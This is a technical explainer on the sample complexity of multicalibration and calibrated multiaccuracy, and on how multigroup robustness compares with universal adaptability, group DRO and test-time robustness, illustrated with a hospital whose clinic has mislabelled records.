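Calibration alone requires on the order of 1/ε² examples and multiaccuracy alone requires (log N)/ε², but achieving both requires more examples than achieving either one. Lu and colleagues determined the rates for calibrated multiaccuracy, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* established the exponent of 3 for multicalibration. The table omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

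| Guarantee | Order of magnitude | 100 groups, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | (log N)/ε² | 46,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | (log N)/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 150,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | (log N)/ε² + (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 400,000 |
| Multicalibration | (log N)/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1 million |

For families whose size grows as a power of 1/ε, log N matters little, so the exponents of 1/ε are 5/2, 8/3 and 3. When log N reaches about 1/ε, all the rates in the table are about 1/ε³, and adding calibration to multiaccuracy does little to increase the number of examples needed. For ε = 0.01, that takes about 10⁴³ groups, roughly the number of intersections of ninety yes/no attributes. If the number of groups is fixed at k, they divide the population into at most 2^k cells, and predicting each cell's average label gives multicalibration with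 on the order of 1/ε² examples.

The number of extra examples depends on how many different prediction values the learner needs. With m values and a sample of n people, about n/m people receive each value, so the average label for each value has a sampling error of about √(m/n). Calibration error adds up the absolute values of these errors, weighted by the share of people who receive each value, so they don't cancel and the total is also about √(m/n). Keeping it below ε takes m/ε² examples, or 1/ε² for each value.

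A predictor can be calibrated while giving every input the same value. The lower bound for multicalibration rules this out with a small family of groups that forces predictions to be close to the true positive rates. It uses nearly 1/ε inputs whose rates rise in small steps. Each rate takes about 1/ε² examples to learn, so learning all of them takes about 1/ε³. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, found the same pattern when a learner predicts k properties of an outcome at once. There are then about (1/ε)^k combinations of values, and the learner needs about 1/ε^(k+2) examples. Predicting the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a patient's hospital stay therefore takes about 1/ε⁵ examples.

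Calibrated multiaccuracy needs fewer values because the learner can round its predictions at random. It learns a detailed score, then rounds it to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities that preserve the average overall and in each group. For example, a score of 0.53 becomes 0.6 with probability 30% and 0.5 with probability 70%. Some people with a final prediction of 0.5 had slightly higher scores and others had slightly lower ones, so the rounding errors partly cancel. Lu and colleagues choose the grid so that they cancel almost completely, which reduces the total rounding error with m values from about 1/m to 1/m². About 1/√ε values are then enough, which for ε = 0.01 means 10 values instead of 100. The cancellation may fail within a particular group, so it doesn't help with multicalibration.

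*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* used a randomised predictor for its upper bound, but Definition 4.2 requires a deterministic one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) justifies the same requirement on practical grounds, since a patient should always receive the same score. Averaging the online learner's rules worked for multiaccuracy but can destroy calibration. Suppose half the population always has label 0 and the other half always has label 1. One rule predicts these labels exactly, and another predicts 0.5 for everyone. Both are calibrated, and so is a random choice between them, but their average predicts 0.25 for people whose label is always 0 and 0.75 for people whose label is always 1.

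*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness in another way and reaches the 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration with a deterministic predictor. For calibrated multiaccuracy, Lu and colleagues prove that a deterministic predictor needs more data than a randomized one unless the family is very large. Their method for reaching the deterministic rate sorts people into categories and gives everyone in a category the average score. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found this construction in a run of about 24 hours. Running the method directly can take exponential time, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can match its rate.

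### Why stability doesn't extend to calibration

The proof that multiaccuracy implies robustness compares p and p' on the same people, the members of C. Calibration concerns sets such as "members of C with a prediction of 0.5", and these sets differ between p and p', so there is no fixed group on which to compare the two predictors. For example, if p predicts 0.5 for everyone in C and p' predicts 0.51, the set contains all of C under p and nobody under p'.

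Two multicalibrated predictors can give very different predictions for the same people. Suppose a group C consists of two halves with positive rates of 0.2 and 0.8. One predictor gives each half its exact rate, and another predicts 0.5 for everyone in C. Both are perfectly calibrated in C. If the family of groups doesn't list the halves separately, a multicalibrated learner could return the first predictor on clean data and the second on altered data, even though the data in C hasn't changed.

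Hu and colleagues note that their results apply to multicalibration with appropriate modifications. A multicalibrated learner is also multiaccurate, so its group averages are certainly robust. Its calibration on the real population is protected too. Suppose p' is multicalibrated on D' with error ε, and write D(x, 1) for the probability of input x together with label 1. If we switch from D' to D while keeping p' fixed, the calibration error on C changes only through changes to people in C. On the clean distribution it is therefore at most

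> ∑ |D(x, 1) − D'(x, 1)| + ∑ |D(x) − D'(x)| + ε

with both sums over the inputs in C. The second sum is the covariate term. The first sum replaces the label term and doesn't allow changes in opposite directions to cancel. When every label in C is reversed, for example, the label term is zero but this sum equals C's whole share of the population. If nothing in C changes, both sums are zero, and p' remains calibrated in C however badly the other data are corrupted.

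### From robust predictions to robust decisions

Calibration is useful because people want to act on predictions. Gibbs and Tibshirani consider a central body with data and statistical expertise that issues predictions to many users. Each user treats the prediction as the true probability and chooses the action with the highest expected benefit. A clinic with a cheap, harmless treatment might treat everyone with a prediction above 0.1, while another clinic might use a threshold of 0.5.

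An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that works well for many such users. For each loss function in a chosen class, its predictions can be converted into actions whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the best rule in a benchmark class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains that the conversion is necessary because the best output depends on the loss. If the true rate is 0.7, the best output is 0.7 for squared error but 1 for absolute error. Multicalibration suffices for omniprediction with a wide range of losses, and calibrated multiaccuracy suffices for some important classes of them.

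Hu and colleagues note that a multicalibrated version of their algorithm would be an omnipredictor with robust predictions, but that the actions based on those predictions might not be robust. They leave this question for future work, and no one appears to have published a direct answer.

The group with two halves shows that multicalibration for C does not guarantee that the actions stay the same. Suppose treating a person incurs a loss of 0.4, and leaving someone with label 1 untreated incurs a loss of 1. Treating is then better for anyone whose probability of label 1 is above 0.4. With the exact rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the clinic treats half of C, and the average loss is 0.3. With a prediction of 0.5 for everyone, it treats all of C, and the average loss is 0.4. The number of treatments doubles and the average loss rises by a third, although C's data and average prediction stay the same.

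Multicalibration does limit how bad the clinic's decisions can be. Among members of C with the same prediction, the prediction matches the actual rate, so the clinic chooses the best single action for them. On average, its decisions in C are therefore at least as good as applying any one action to the whole group, apart from the calibration error. In the example, the best single action is to treat everyone, at a cost of 0.4. By the bound above, changes outside C can't remove this limit.

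Du and colleagues address the actions directly, for two models that are about equally accurate. Their algorithm, ReDCal, first reduces the differences between the models' predictions. Then, for each possible action, it corrects a model's average prediction over the people for whom that model recommends the action. The final models agree on both predictions and actions for almost everyone. But the algorithm needs both models and a reliable sample from the real population, and someone with only altered data has neither p nor such a sample.

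Another approach is to make decisions less sensitive to small changes. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) addresses a related problem, that a small calibration error can cause a large loss when decisions change abruptly at a threshold. It adds noise to the predictions. If a predictor is within ε of perfect calibration, the noise reduces its calibration error for decision-makers to the order of √ε, the best such post-processing can achieve in general.

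Noise also makes decisions more stable. If a clinic adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each prediction before applying a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the probability of treatment from 55% to 45%. Without noise, the probability would fall from 100% to 0%. In the extreme case, the clinic treats each person with a probability equal to the prediction. The expected share of people treated in each group is then the group's average prediction, so multigroup robustness applies directly to the treatment rates. However, the clinic makes more mistakes, because for people with a true rate of 0.8, a threshold gives the wrong decision 20% of the time and random treatment 32% of the time. Two patients with identical records may also receive different treatment.

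## How does this differ from other guarantees against distribution shift?

Multigroup robustness compares two predictors that one algorithm learns from two versions of the training data. Most other guarantees limit a single predictor's error when the population, the group weights or the inputs change. The term "subgroup robustness" can mislead because, as Hu and colleagues note, it usually refers to performance in the worst-off group, not to protecting one group from changes in another group's data.

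### A clinic with wrong labels

Suppose a hospital has ten clinics with equal numbers of patients. In each clinic, half the patients are women, and 20% of patients have a certain disease (label 1). A coding error at clinic 10 gives label 1 to another 30% of its patients, split equally between women and men. All other records are correct. The recorded disease rate is therefore 50% at clinic 10 and 23% across the hospital.

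If every clinic is a group in the family and the slack is 0.001, multigroup robustness limits the change in the average prediction for each of the other nine clinics to 0.001/0.1, or 1 percentage point. Clinic 10 has a label term of 0.03, so its average may change by up to 31 points. A learner that is also accurate in expectation has to predict about 50% for that clinic. A bound based on total corruption would use only the fact that 3% of all labels are wrong, regardless of which clinics they belong to.

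### Using a predictor on a new population

Suppose a model learns from one hospital's correct records, and other hospitals want to estimate how common the disease is among their own patients, for whom they have no labels. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows when a single predictor can work for all of them.

Let D be the source distribution, from which the predictor p learns, and T the target distribution, on which someone uses it. Kim and colleagues assume covariate shift in the standard sense, so the probability r(x) that a person with input x has label 1 is the same under both. The *density ratio* w(x) = T(x)/D(x) measures how much more common x is in the target. Then

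> ∑ T(x)·(r(x) − p(x)) = ∑ D(x)·w(x)·(r(x) − p(x))

with both sums over all inputs. The left side is the error of the average prediction on the target. The right side is a signed group error on the source, with w in place of a group. A group is a function that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and nothing in the definition of multiaccuracy prevents us from using functions with other values. If p has an error of at most α for the function w, its average on the target is off by at most α. The learner needs no data from the target, but w has to be among the functions for which it is multiaccurate.

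For example, suppose women make up half the source population and 80% of the target population, and the distribution within each sex is the same in both. Then w is 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men. If a predictor's multiaccuracy error is at most 0.01 on each sex, its error on the target is at most 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.02.

In the earlier example with three coins, the predictor was perfectly multiaccurate for all groups that depend on the first two coins. If the third coin always lands heads in the target population, the density ratio w is far from the class because it depends only on the third coin, which none of the groups uses. The average label is then 3/4, but the average prediction is 1/4.

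In practice, nobody knows w exactly. If the class contains an approximation c, the error on the target is at most

> α + average of |w(x) − c(x)| over the source

because r(x) − p(x) always lies between −1 and 1.

Kim and colleagues compare this approach with *propensity score weighting*, the usual method for such problems. An analyst estimates how likely each kind of person is to come from the target rather than the source, then weights the labelled source records accordingly. This requires a new estimate for every target. Kim and colleagues prove that the predictor's error is at most the error of the weighted estimate, plus α, plus the average distance between the estimated and the true weights. By the calculation above, the last two terms alone bound the predictor's error.

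They tested the method on two US health surveys with different mixes of people, using one to estimate 15-year mortality in the other. The table shows errors in percentage points, with positive numbers for estimates that are too high. The last column shows the errors of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) corrected to be multiaccurate.

| Group | True rate | Source average | Propensity weights | Random forest | Corrected forest |
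|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | −4.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The correction helped in all four rows, but the result for the youngest adults was still slightly worse than using the source average. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues artificially exaggerated the shift. Corrections based on decision trees worked well when a decision tree had generated the shift and badly when a logistic model had, so the choice of class matters in practice as well as in the theorem.

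### What the covariate-shift assumption adds

Assuming that r(x) stays fixed can make the bound much smaller. In the earlier example, a positive cell with 20% of the population and a negative cell with 10% swapped shares, and the bound was 0.3 plus the slack. If both cells are in the family, each with an error of at most 0.01, the density ratios of 1/2 and 2 give a bound of 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025.

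The assumption also helps in the earlier survey example, where missing answers from outside group C raised its share of the records from 20% to a third. If we treat the survey as the source and the real population as the target, w is 0.6 for everyone in C, so the signed error on C in the real population is 0.6 times the error in the survey. This holds only if people with the same recorded inputs are equally likely to answer whatever their label. If vaccinated people are more willing to answer a survey about vaccination, r(x) differs between the survey and the population, and the argument fails.

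The assumption also fails for clinic 10, where patients' chance of having the disease is 50% according to the records but should be 20%. If the inputs include the clinic, the assumption still holds for the other nine clinics, so the predictor can give accurate averages for a new population of patients like theirs. Otherwise, the false labels distort the recorded rates for similar patients at every clinic.

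### Carrying group averages to the target

Predictions can be accurate on average over the whole target and still have errors within groups. A 2026 theorem by Ye and Li extends the result to groups, several source populations and other predictions such as quantiles, but it still assumes covariate shift.

For the average label in group C to be right on the target, the class has to contain the product of the density ratio w and the group, which equals w inside C and 0 outside it. For example, if the target has more old people and we want accurate averages for women, the class must contain a function that weights women by age. The error on each group is at most α plus a term for how badly the class approximates w. Ye and Li state this for functions whose mean square is bounded. The argument also requires the product of two such functions to be bounded, which is always true for groups and labels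 of 0 and 1.

They also apply the theorem in reverse, using any non-negative function h in the class to define a target. Each input's share of that target is proportional to h(x) times its share of the source. The error on the target is at most α divided by the source average of h. If h is the indicator of a group that makes up 2% of the source, the bound is α/0.02, so it is weak for small groups in the same way as Definition 4.2.

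Ye and Li simulated nonlinear shifts that they had not built into the method, and corrections based on trees reduced errors much more than constant or linear ones. They therefore suggest trees as a safer default when little is known about the likely shift.

### When the labels change too

In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that r(x) is fixed and let a group function h(x, y) depend on the label as well as the input. Their version of multicalibration requires the average of h(x, y)·(y − v) to be zero among people with any given prediction v.

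If h is the ratio T(x, y)/D(x, y), this average on the source is proportional to the average of y − v on the target among people with prediction v, so the condition means that the predictor is calibrated on the target. If the condition holds for the ratio of every possible target, the predictor is calibrated on all of them.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the mean squared violation is at most α, relabelling the predictor's outputs, for instance by replacing every 0.6 with 0.7, can reduce its squared error on a target by at most 2√α. For α = 0.0001, that is 0.02. A predictor that uses more of the input could still be much more accurate on the same target.

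The guarantee is useful when some inputs have a stable relationship with the label. Suppose that in every hospital, patients have an 80% chance of disease if a blood test is positive and a 20% chance if it is negative. In some hospitals but not all, patients scanned at the bedside are sicker than other patients. A predictor that uses only the blood test is calibrated at every hospital, while one that also uses the type of scan may be more accurate at the hospital where it was trained but wrong at another.

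When group functions depend only on inputs, the Bayes-optimal predictor always satisfies the condition. When they also depend on labels, there may be no predictor that does. For example, with h(x, y) = y, the condition holds only if the predictor predicts every label exactly, which is impossible when labels are noisy.

The hospital has the same problem. The coding error changes no inputs, so any fixed predictor has the same average prediction on the recorded data and on the real population. Calibration on both would require this average to be 23% on the records and 20% in reality. We could require calibration on the real population alone by weighting clinic 10's positive records by 0.4 and its negative records by 1.6, but we would have to know how many of the labels are wrong to choose these weights.

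Wu and colleagues also gave an algorithm and tested it on predicting income for occupations that were not in the training data. Its root-mean-square error was 0.43, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training and 0.33 for a model trained on the target data.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) trains a predictor to minimise its largest group loss. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, describe it as preparing for the worst mixture of the groups. The two descriptions are equivalent because a weighted average of group losses is never larger than the largest of them.

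This goal does not prevent bad data in one group from changing predictions in another, and can make the effect worse. Suppose the hospital's model must give everyone the same prediction v. A clinic with positive rate r then has an average squared error of r(1 − r) + (v − r)². On the altered records, that is

- 0.16 + (v − 0.2)² for each of the nine clinics with correct labels
- 0.25 + (v − 0.5)² for clinic 10

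Clinic 10's error is lowest at v = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The other clinics' error is also 0.25 there, so group DRO predicts 0.5. Ordinary least squares would predict the overall average, 0.23. The coding error therefore raises predictions at the other nine clinics by 30 points under group DRO, but by only 3 points under least squares. The effect is larger under group DRO because false labels make a group harder to predict, and group DRO gives the most weight to the hardest group.

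A model with a separate prediction for each clinic could avoid this, but the objective doesn't require it to. Once clinic 10 has an error of 0.25, any prediction from 0 to 0.5 at the other clinics leaves the largest error unchanged.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider group shifts together with false labels. They study a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and applies a fixed function such as max(0, t). The learner knows each example's group, and an adversary may have chosen the labels arbitrarily. Within every group, extreme inputs must be rare and the inputs must vary enough in all directions.

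Let OPT be the largest group loss of the best neuron. Cao and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds weights within squared distance C·OPT + ε of the best neuron's weights, where C is a constant. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of d/ε² examples from each group, where d is the number of inputs to the neuron. C must be larger than 1 because no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve C = 1 in this setting, even with one group.

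Even with this bound, errors at clinic 10 can affect the other clinics. OPT and the best neuron are both defined on the labels that the learner receives, so the false labels can change which neuron is best. They can also increase OPT, which loosens the bound for every clinic.

Konti and colleagues address a different weakness of group DRO, its reliance on accurate data about each group. Their method also covers every distribution within a chosen distance of each group's data. If changing one label counts as 1 unit of distance, a chosen distance of 0.3 would include clinic 10's true distribution. The method would then limit the loss on the true labels, but it would also have to protect against many other errors of the same size. It still wouldn't limit how far predictions for one clinic move when another clinic's records change.

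### Altered inputs after training

In *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning using ERM*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024) consider an adversary who changes the input at the moment of prediction. In a *patch attack*, for example, the adversary replaces a small part of an image. A patch of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. The *robust loss* counts an image as an error if any of the allowed changes leads to a wrong answer. They aim for a low robust loss on each of many subgroups, even when no classifier is right on every image under every change.

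Robustness to altered inputs doesn't imply multigroup robustness. Empirical risk minimisation over "always 0" and "always 1" returns a classifier that ignores its input, so no patch can affect it, but changing eleven training labels reversed all its predictions. Multigroup robustness doesn't imply robustness to altered inputs either, because a predictor can have stable group averages even if a patch on one scan changes that patient's prediction from 0 to 1. At the hospital, robustness to altered inputs would protect patients at each clinic from altered scans, but it would not limit the effect of clinic 10's false labels on the other clinics.

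### Does the choice of groups matter?

All the group-based guarantees depend on choosing suitable groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters for four existing methods, including group DRO.

Alloula and colleagues' experiments imitate a real problem with chest X-rays. A model diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other, and balancing the sexes in the training data didn't help. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared at different rates in men and women. Alloula and colleagues built a similar pattern into four datasets. In their X-ray dataset, patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid around the lungs and patients without one usually didn't. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but for only half of each in the test data.

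The table averages results over the four datasets and two methods, group DRO and resampling (which balances the groups in each training batch). The columns give accuracy for the worse-off sex, or the worse-off group on the corresponding attribute in the other datasets, and the accuracy gap between the two groups.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
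| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex did no better than grouping at random, even though accuracy differed between the sexes. Across all four methods, grouping by sex reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. This is because at least 80% of each sex follows the misleading pattern, so no weighting of the sexes can reduce that share to half, but weighting by pacemaker and label can. Splitting useful groups further did little harm, and the two methods still beat ordinary training when up to half the group labels were wrong.

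These results concern one kind of bias in partly artificial data, and Alloula and colleagues knew its cause in advance. The results also don't apply directly to Definition 4.2, whose groups can't depend on the label. Under that definition, adding a group to the family never removes the bound for another group, so choosing groups badly is less risky. But leaving out the relevant group can still make the guarantee useless.

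Suppose the hospital's family of groups contains only women and men. After the coding error, 23% of each sex have label 1 in the records, so a model that predicts 0.23 for everyone is perfectly multiaccurate on those records. Predictions at the nine other clinics rise from 0.20 to 0.23 without violating any bound. If the family also included the clinics, this 3-point rise would exceed the 1-point limit. Groups defined by where the records came from, such as clinics, devices or survey providers, are therefore worth including alongside demographic groups.

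### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | What changes | What it bounds | What it needs | Effect of clinic 10's false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multigroup robustness to distribution shift | Training distribution, inputs and labels | Change in each group's average prediction | Clinics in the group family | At most 1 point at each other clinic, up to 31 points at clinic 10 |
| Universal adaptability | Mix of inputs in the target | Error of the average on the target | Fixed label probabilities, density ratio near a known class | Accurate averages only for patients like those at the other nine clinics |
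| Multicalibration with joint groups | Inputs and labels in the target | Calibration error on each target | Known density ratios, and a predictor that satisfies all conditions | No predictor is calibrated on both the recorded and the real labels |
| Group DRO | Weights of the groups | Largest group loss | Known groups with reliable data | Predictions at other clinics can rise by 30 points |
| Test-time robustness on subgroups | Individual inputs after training | Loss under the worst allowed change, in each subgroup | A specified set of allowed changes | No limit on spillover to other clinics |
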